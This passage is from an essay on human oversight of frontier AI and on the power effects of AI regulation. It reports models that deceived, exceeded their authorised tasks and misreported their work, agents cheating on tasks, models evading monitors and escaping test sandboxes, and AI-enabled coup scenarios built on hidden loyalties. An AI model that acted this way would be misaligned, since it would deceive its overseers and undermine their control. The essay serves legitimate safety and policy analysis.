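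Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses it thought riskiest, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, automated detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and flag anything suspicious for more elaborate automated investigation. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff from three teams, who must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

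This puts people on the loop, but work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe, whereas in most of the arrangements described so far it continues unless somebody objects. A tired or uncertain reviewer therefore causes a delay instead of an accident.

An hour is still a long time for software. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop a research job. Nearly all of the hour is therefore spent noticing the problem and deciding whether to act. For the most obvious danger, a model in training reaching the internet, OpenAI has removed the human decision, and the job stops automatically if a monitor detects the connection.

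Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. On a fixed stock of chips, a job that used to take 50 days would take 60. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. The delays with known dates are weeks long, much shorter than the years in Bostrom's models. OpenAI also expected its new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems, who are short of time to fix the flaws that AI finds.

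Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Two companies with similar incidents thus made opposite decisions within a week, and no outside body had a duty to judge which was right.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is the clearest known case of a safety review stopping the release of a frontier model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed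 within its authorised task and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

The fault was closely related to the intended improvement, which was to make GPT-6.1 Astra much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Jain told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The same persistence that helps a model get past a software bug is dangerous when the obstacle is a security rule.

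Users waited at most about seven weeks beyond the planned date, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. They had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on harms that never had a chance to occur. Suppose users would have given the withheld model 10 million tasks a day, and it would have saved 50 cents' worth of time on each compared with the old version. A 30-day delay would then lose $150 million. If the model would also have exceeded its instructions in one more task per 1,000, at an average cost of $100, the delay would prevent $30 million of damage. On these invented numbers, the delay loses $120 million overall, so OpenAI should have released the model unless waiting also removed at least a 1.2% chance of a $10 billion accident. The decision to wait is easiest to defend as insurance against a rare and very large failure.

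In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers reported that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated tests looked good and trial users liked it. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their worst ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Human reviewers noticed a problem in both cases, but in 2025 OpenAI gave their concerns less weight than the scores. By September 2026, the company had tests for deception and a standard that a model could fail.

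Reviewers can also act before release. OpenAI found that a model built for long tasks had taken actions it shouldn't have during internal use, and redeployed it with a monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause them. When the company replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI has since added alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. This partly covers the period before release, when some laws don't yet apply, but only for as long as the company chooses to keep the rule.

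### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". To support this estimate, the report argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and probably have no severe hidden misalignment. If they do have such misalignment, it argues, monitoring and other safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

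In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed, for METR, Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

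Why the reason matters is easiest to see in a simple product:

risk = m × c × u

Here m is the chance that a model has seriously harmful goals, c the chance that it is capable enough to act on them covertly, and u the chance that safeguards and human reviewers then fail to stop it. If m is 5%, c is 1% and u is 50%, the risk is 0.025%. If a later model raises c to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1.25%, fifty times as high.

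Human oversight mostly affects u. Halving u lowers the risk by about 0.01 percentage points in the first case and about 0.6 in the second. By the earlier calculation, a year's delay has to lower the risk by roughly 0.6 points to be worthwhile for people alive today. The three inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. But if METR is right that limited capability is the main thing keeping risk low, oversight has contributed little to safety so far and will have to contribute much more as models improve.

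In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Newer models were in use by the time the review appeared, almost four months after the date it assessed.

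*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no. METR is small, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and by its own account has staff with strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the published criticism is blunt enough to suggest that METR wasn't simply being polite. Still, the review did not overturn the conclusion most useful to Anthropic, that the risk was low, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind it.

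Anthropic's report also discloses lapses in the company's oversight. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, the company exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

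### Models that are harder to watch

Today's leading models usually reason in ordinary language before they answer. This chain of thought is one of the best tools for supervising them, because a monitor can sometimes read a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that this tool is getting weaker. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

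The researchers told the models to escape, so the last finding concerns the models' ability to escape, not their inclination. It is still bad news for oversight. Better training or more time for reviewers could raise d, the catch rate in the break-even rule for review. But if each generation of models is harder to read, d falls even when reviewers do their jobs as well as before.

OpenAI built traps to see whether models facing very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out. It may have behaved well because OpenAI trained it better, or because it recognised the traps. Better training probably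 accounts for much of the improvement, since OpenAI put a lot of work into it, but the test alone can't show whether Astra also recognised the traps.

The security startup Gray Swan provides a comparison that doesn't come from a developer. In early December 2026 it launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The last column below adds what those rates would mean for a person who checks the work and catches 80% of the cheating:

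| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Runs to check for each case caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 156 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 2 to 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 2 |

Switching from the worst of these models to the best would remove almost 99% of the cheating, more than reviewers managed in any of the medical experiments. In ordinary use, choosing a better-behaved model may therefore do more good than adding a reviewer. But reviewers would also find it harder to stay alert, as the contracting paradox predicts. The scenarios presumably tempt agents more than ordinary work does, so the ranking of models is more informative than the percentages. The tracker also has the same weakness as OpenAI's traps, because a model that cheats only when it is sure nobody is testing it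 would score well.

### More work than people can check

Lermen argued in 2026 that automated AI research produces more than people can check. At Anthropic, Claude already leads about a quarter of research work, and the company's systems flag 100,000 transcripts each week, of which people read about 50. If reading a transcript properly takes half an hour, the company would need 1,250 full-time reviewers to read every flagged transcript. If the volume doubled every six months, it would need 20,000 reviewers in two years, and few people have the skills to do this work.

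People don't have to read every transcript to find a recurring flaw, because a modest sample will expose it. But a sample would almost certainly miss a single harmful act, such as one alteration to the code that trains the next model, so people depend on the AI that ranks the transcripts to find it. Lermen's argument is therefore a strong objection to the claim that people check the research themselves, but a weaker one to the claim that they supervise an AI that checks it. Relying on that AI requires evidence that it checks well, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are discouraging.

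An external review of Google DeepMind's safety case also questions the case's reliance on human oversight. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. If a safety case relies on people noticing misbehaviour, the developer should be able to give the measured rate at which they notice it when a system is trying to hide it.

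Few experiments have tried to measure how much human oversight catches. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research had GPT-4 hide deliberate flaws in computer programs. A weaker model that they trusted scored how suspicious each program looked, and humans audited the few with the highest scores. This stopped much more sabotage than auditing programs at random. But the researchers assumed that auditors would recognise any flaw in the programs they checked, which is the step most in doubt.

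In a 2025 Anthropic test, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then gave four teams of auditors three days to identify it. Three teams could examine the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. The test covered only four teams and one planted objective, but the difference in results is a good argument for giving outside reviewers more than a written report.

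### Reasons to doubt the alarm

A sceptic can accept every incident described here and still think that loss of control is remote. There were few incidents, and Anthropic's four cases came from one partner's mistake, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two companies' disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, which people can control with familiar methods such as restricting what each program may access. On this view, the incidents were security lapses, and the remedy is better security.

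Many of the tests are also contrived. Researchers remove safeguards, set impossible tasks, leave a tempting shortcut and count how often the model takes it. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute itself compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In their view, both relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and read human motives into the behaviour they observed. For example, a model told in a test that it will be shut down may copy itself to another server only because that continues the story it was given.

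Companies also have a financial incentive to announce that a model is too dangerous to release, because the announcement implies that the model is powerful. Axios notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. OpenAI revealed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

But companies also have reasons to play incidents down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration for the incidents and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. Disclosure also brought the prospect of a European investigation, which is a large risk to take for publicity.

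The sceptics seem right that these incidents are poor evidence of AI systems seeking power, since Claude had instructions to hack and believed, or at least had reason to believe, that its targets were simulated. Their conclusion that human oversight is unnecessary is less convincing. Unsecured systems and unread logs are failures of oversight whether or not the model was seeking power, and people still need to check that the security controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are in place.

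### Disasters that leave no record

A year without a catastrophe may mean that reviewers prevented one or that there was no danger to begin with. People whom oversight saved from a runaway AI would therefore go unnoticed, as do patients who die waiting for a drug. Suppose one person believes that frontier models carry a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe, which oversight cuts to 0.1%, and another believes that the chance is 0.1% with or without oversight. Both are 99.9% confident that a year with oversight will pass without a catastrophe, so no number of such years will settle their disagreement.

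The two people do expect different near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this idea to estimate the chance of very rare accidents. When a pump or a power supply fails at a reactor, its analysts calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed and the core been damaged. They class any event with a chance above one in a million as a precursor and track the totals. Six AI incidents have a known account, four at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the AI Security Institute. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 0.06%, and if each had a one-in-100 chance, it would be about 6%. Analysts can work out the right figure for a reactor from its blueprints, but an AI agent has none, so this calculation mainly shows what people disagree about.

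Nobody at Anthropic stopped the four incidents there, because nobody knew about them at the time. The narrow task or the model's limited abilities may have limited the damage, but human monitoring did not. This fits METR's judgement about where safety currently comes from, and it means the four incidents can't count as successes for oversight.

People often mistake a narrow escape for evidence of safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, hot gas had damaged the seals in its booster rockets on several flights, and managers took each safe return as a sign that the design had more than enough safety margin. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that participants who learned that an earlier gamble had ended without harm were more willing to take the next one.

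Reports of near misses also have to reach the people who could learn from them. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report. AI has no reporting system as established as this, although Britain wants its proposed Manchester Compact to cover the disclosure of incidents. Disclosure has already helped once, since Anthropic looked for its own escapes only after OpenAI announced one. The disclosure delayed no product, and it led to the discovery of intrusions that the victims might otherwise never have heard about.

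Companies could test their reviewers before the next accident by staging harmless escapes without warning the staff on duty, as hospitals do with fire drills. They would record how many escapes the staff catch and how long it takes. A few dozen drills would give OpenAI a measured time in place of its 30-minute target, and would give the rest of the industry its first real estimate of u.

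## Evidence on who gains power from oversight rules

Drills would show how well a company's reviewers work, but not whether the company should be in charge of them. An oversight rule can concentrate power by driving small firms out of a market, giving officials a say over which models exist, or leaving companies free to use systems that nobody else may have. Leaving companies without oversight also concentrates power, so critics and defenders of oversight both say they are resisting concentration. Most of the evidence for either side comes from other industries.

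### What compliance costs a small firm

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's turnover than of a large firm's. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites an industry estimate of €300,000 a year for complying with the EU's AI Act, including more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. That is 15% of turnover for a company with €2 million in annual turnover and 0.003% for one with €10 billion.

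The European Commission's 2021 estimates were far lower. It expected a developer to spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system comply, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The industry estimate is at least 20 times the Commission's estimate for the developer, though it covers a company's spending for a year, while the Commission's figures cover a single system.

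The €31 billion in the headline matches a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, of the Act's cost over its first five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the think tank had applied a rate meant for high-risk systems to all AI spending, when they expected only 5% to 15% of systems to count as high-risk.

Since the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, all these figures are forecasts, and the highest come from groups that want lighter rules. The German AI Association (2026) says the Act has put "disproportionate burdens" on small firms, and cites the Commission's estimate that businesses will save €5 billion by 2029. But that estimate covers a wider package that also simplified rules on data and cookies. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of small app developers,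 although Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding.

After Congress tightened the rules on listed companies' accounts, audit fees were a proportionally heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the smallest companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, about nine times the 13 cents paid by the largest.

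### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes close to an experiment on whether such a burden changes a market. The law, which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what firms may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites through 2018. Their software visited each site while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside vendors the site used for tasks such as showing advertisements and measuring its audience.

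| | Use of vendors after one week | Use at the end of 2018 | Concentration after one week | Concentration at the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −15% | back to its old level | +17% | back to its old level |
| Advertising vendors | −24% | −6% | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The measure of concentration rises as a few vendors take a larger share. A 17% increase is equivalent to a market of ten equal vendors shrinking to between eight and nine. Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase.

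Regulators issued no fines in this market until the end of 2020, so websites weren't reacting to punishment. They had to decide which vendors to keep while the law was still unclear, and tended to keep the biggest. A well-known vendor may have a better product, and may also seem less legally risky. The later recovery is harder to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade. Even after returning to its old level, vendor use could still have been lower than it would otherwise have been. Johnson and colleagues therefore put more weight on the short-run figures.

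The effects on mobile apps look much larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. An app with few users earns little, so even a small compliance cost can make it not worth keeping.

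The lost apps included some that people would have wanted. Developers can't predict well which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law will eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32%, not counting the value of privacy. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it.

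GDPR applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was based, so the study has no good comparison group. Google was also removing apps for its own reasons, and said it took down more than 700,000 in 2017. The survey is good evidence that GDPR drove some apps out, but a third is probably too high an estimate of the share that left because of it.

### Rules that apply only to the largest models

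GDPR covers hobbyist app developers as well as Facebook, but most frontier AI rules apply only above a threshold. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), this is usually an amount of training compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, above which a developer faces more scrutiny. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training at that level costs around $100 million, and counts fewer than ten developers above a threshold about a seventh as high. A developer that can spend $100 million on training can afford a €300,000 compliance bill, which would add about 0.3% to that cost. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argue that such developers can afford heavier duties too.

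The apps study therefore applies poorly to frontier models, because nobody makes one as a sideline and withdraws it over the paperwork. Johnson and colleagues' finding applies better because it concerns what customers do. A hospital choosing between an officially tested model and one from a small developer that was exempt from testing may well pick the tested one, to protect itself if something goes wrong. The small developer would then lose customers because of the exemption, even though it saved money.

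Waiting would be the main cost of an approval rule for a frontier start-up. A start-up with $1 billion in the bank that spends $100 million a month would use up 30% of its money during a three-month review, before it had sold anything, while an established company could keep selling its previous model. OpenAI was able to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to the FDA waited 7.2 months longer for approval than the companies that followed. The delay cost at least 7% as much as bringing the device to market, and small firms were less likely to go first. The technology's novelty explained little of the wait, but approvals came faster once the agency had published guidelines. This suggests that an AI regulator could reduce the advantage that approval rules give large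 companies by publishing its standard before anyone applies.

A fixed threshold also comes to cover smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* (2024) forecast that a model which then cost more than $150 million to train would cost $1 million by 2028. To match that fall in cost and keep exempting small developers, a regulator would have to raise the threshold by a factor of about 3.5 each year. But the $1 million model would be as capable as the $150 million one, and no less dangerous. Raising the threshold would therefore protect competition but leave the public less protected, at least until people have learned to defend themselves against models that capable.

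Some laws add a second condition to avoid this choice. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts start-ups from those duties, including any that have a dangerous model but few customers. Developers may also try to stay under a compute threshold by further training someone else's model. *Defending Compute Thresholds* proposes counting this extra training when it uses more than 15% of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that much extra training would cost more than $15 million, which most small firms can't afford.

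### The power to refuse

The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states, as a famous example of a captured regulator. The board approved no new major carriers in 40 years, although it received 79 applications from 1950 to 1974. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's control, charged roughly half as much over similar distances.

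The US Civil Aeronautics Board judged whether the public needed another airline, which invited existing airlines to argue that it didn't. From 1958, a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulated safety. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 but kept the safety rules, and fatal accidents kept becoming rarer. An AI regulator that could consider only whether a model was dangerous would give incumbents fewer grounds for opposing competitors, though they could still exaggerate the dangers of a rival's model.

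Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The aircraft had government approval, although *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026, reprinted from The Conversation) treats the case as a failure of self-regulation. A licence can reassure the public without making anything safer, and if people then take fewer precautions, it is worse than no licence.

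Politicians can also misuse approval powers. In September 1972 Richard Nixon said on tape that the *Washington Post* would have "damnable" problems renewing the licences of its television stations. His allies then challenged the licences of two of the stations, both in Florida. The company kept both licences after a long fight and a steep fall in its share price.

In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute put federal contracts at risk. If the government could also have blocked model releases, it could have threatened the company's whole business. It wouldn't need to refuse approval to do this. If it gave a favoured company an answer in one month and another company an answer in four, the second company's model might be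 out of date by then.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes extending official control to training. Governments would allow access to large numbers of advanced chips only to those who joined the regulatory scheme, and only developers who accepted oversight could train risky frontier systems. Officials would then decide which models get built, and outsiders could not examine a model that officials had blocked.

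Informal pressure also has dangers. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Trump had endorsed a voluntary system in which AI companies would regulate themselves. Weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and the White House announced that reporting such incidents was "not optional". Requiring reports is sensible, but when officials set duties by announcement, a company has no text to comply with and no clear ground for appeal. A statute with narrow limits may therefore leave less room for favouritism than no statute.

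### Restricted outside, in use inside

A rule that delays release doesn't stop the developer from using the model. Anthropic's research staff were already working with Mythos Preview in March 2026, and they continued to have access when the company then gave outside access only to selected organisations for security work. The company had a good reason for this limit, since defenders needed time to fix flaws before attackers could find them.

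The size of this advantage depends on how much the model speeds up research. If it makes its developer's research s times as fast, and rivals would get the same benefit from buying access, a release delay of d months gives the developer extra progress worth

d × (s − 1) months

If s is 2, which is METR's rough estimate for Anthropic, a six-month delay gives a six-month advantage. The advantage falls to less than two months if s is 1.3 and rises to a year if s is 3. The formula overstates the advantage over close competitors, because they have strong models of their own, but it is fairly accurate for universities and start-ups.

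Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objected to this arrangement in June 2026 (reproduced in Willison 2026). He proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for frontier research while saying it would sabotage others who tried. Howard does not want to slow AI research, but he argued that a leading laboratory that does should slow its own research first.

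The proposal is good at preventing a company from using its lead to extend that lead, but less good at slowing AI down. The frontier would keep advancing if the second-placed laboratory used the leader's model to overtake it, because the new leader would then have to stop and the old one could start again. This contradicts Howard's claim that the frontier would by definition stop advancing. A company could also avoid the restriction by not submitting its best model for ranking. Giving everyone access would also give it to attackers, whom Anthropic was trying to keep out.

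A less drastic rule would require a developer to test a model to the standard required for release before using it widely in its own research. Testing delays would then hold back the developer as well as its customers. Someone would have to check which models the developer was using internally, which is hard to do from outside.

### Rules proposed by the companies they cover

In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but their support did little to reassure the critics.

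Dave Karpf replied within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every step Amodei proposes would benefit Anthropic, which is ahead and already does much of the testing it wants others to do. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf answers that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's employees beside them earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the industry's funders pay them well, they resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

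Research on patent examiners supports the worry that evaluators will favor companies that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be of lower quality. But a 2014 study by David Lucca and colleagues found that more American bank regulators left for the industry when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were hiring them for their expertise rather than rewarding leniency. Making evaluators wait before joining a company would reduce the temptation to favor it, but might also make it harder to recruit good people.

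EconoTimes suspects that a slowdown would be a strategic retreat for the leading AI companies. It argues that a slowdown could delay stricter laws, and that expensive standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. A slowdown would also let the leading companies concentrate on profits and give them a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving. The need for an excuse fits the facts poorly, since METR found in October that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. The other motives are plausible, and companies could have any of them without lying about safety.

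Competition law would normally treat rivals that agree to release better products more slowly as a cartel, which is why Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The request deserves suspicion, but it addresses a real problem, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. An exemption limited to exchanging safety information and agreeing on tests would be harder to abuse than one that let companies agree on release dates.

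Some of the criticism comes from Anthropic's investors. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded Palantir, praises Anthropic's performance but warns that the regulations it supports could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He also invests in other technology firms, so he isn't arguing purely against his own interests.

In a February interview, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how power was concentrating in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, 2026). A month earlier, he had listed AI companies among the dangers of AI (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In a June essay, he recalled the East India Company and argued that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of the technology. Lawfare notes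 that he has repeatedly wanted to spare smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier from oversight rules. That would protect firms that build products with AI, but not a firm trying to compete with Anthropic at the frontier.

These statements don't show whether the proposals are good. Seat belt laws benefited seat belt manufacturers and still saved lives. A more useful test is whether a rule could hurt the company that proposes it. Embedded evaluators whom Anthropic chooses and can dismiss would not hurt it much. A government power to block its releases, which Amodei also supports, could hurt it badly, and Anthropic could not opt out once the power was law.

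### Power without oversight

The concentration that Karpf and Lonsdale fear already exists, and strict AI rules didn't cause it. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new expert agency. They argue that the United States never properly regulated the markets that AI depends on, such as search, cloud computing and app stores, and that these markets became highly concentrated anyway. Digital advertising supports their account. According to the GDPR study, Google and Facebook took 56% of the world's spending on digital advertising. They built most of that position before the law took effect, and the law then added a little to it.

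Light regulation may not be why a few large firms dominate digital markets, because these markets tend to concentrate whatever the law. A search engine improves as more people use it, and few firms can afford to train a frontier model. This tendency also weakens the claim that a market without oversight rules would stay open to newcomers. VandeHei and Allen compare today's AI companies to the robber barons because their leaders are deciding privately how to share fortunes as large as some national economies.

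Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took the argument much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry on working, and any of them can refuse or warn others. Advanced AI could do their jobs, and the would-be ruler would then need hardly anyone's consent. The paper concentrates on three dangers:

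- leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally;
- someone could build hidden loyalties into a system that others trust, including copies of it that the army uses;
- a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

A plot is harder to keep secret when more people could expose it. As a rough calculation, suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. If 1,000 people know, the chance that it stays secret is about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is 90%. If there are also ten outside evaluators in the building, each with a 20% chance of noticing and speaking up, the chance of secrecy falls to about 10%. Real people influence one another, so these chances aren't independent, but the calculation shows why Davidson and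 colleagues want outsiders to have access to what a company is doing.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a seizure of power might begin. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next model before anyone else knows what it can do, and gradually start using it for their own purposes.

Davidson and colleagues' remedies include audits for hidden loyalties, rules on how leaders may use AI, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. Audits seem feasible, at least for crude cases. In the Anthropic experiment on hidden objectives, only the teams with access to the training data and weights succeeded. An auditor looking for secret loyalties would need the same access.

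There are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is near. It would require AI that can replace soldiers and administrators, and robots or weapons for the AI to control. Rival companies and foreign governments with similar systems would resist. AI systems might also refuse to take part, if their developers have trained them to obey the law. But several of these protections result from oversight, and somebody would have to verify that a company had trained its systems to refuse orders from its own chief executive.

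The same argument applies to governments, which already have armies. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as chief executives. A president who wanted to stay in office would have good reason to seek control of an agency that had sole authority to approve models and sole access to those it had refused. The argument therefore supports outside review by several bodies that answer to different people, rather than by one powerful regulator.

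### Ways to spread the power

Licensing several private auditors would avoid having a single gatekeeper. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), Dean Ball favours private auditors supervised by government, as in financial auditing. He estimates that listed companies pay their financial auditors less than 0.10% of revenue on average. Ball advises two organisations in this field and holds a small stake in one of them. He admits that auditors could become captured, lobby against newcomers or reduce audits to box-checking.

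Competition between auditors can make capture worse when clients choose their own auditors. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that ratings from the two dominant credit-rating agencies became more generous and predicted defaults less well as a third agency, Fitch, won business from them.

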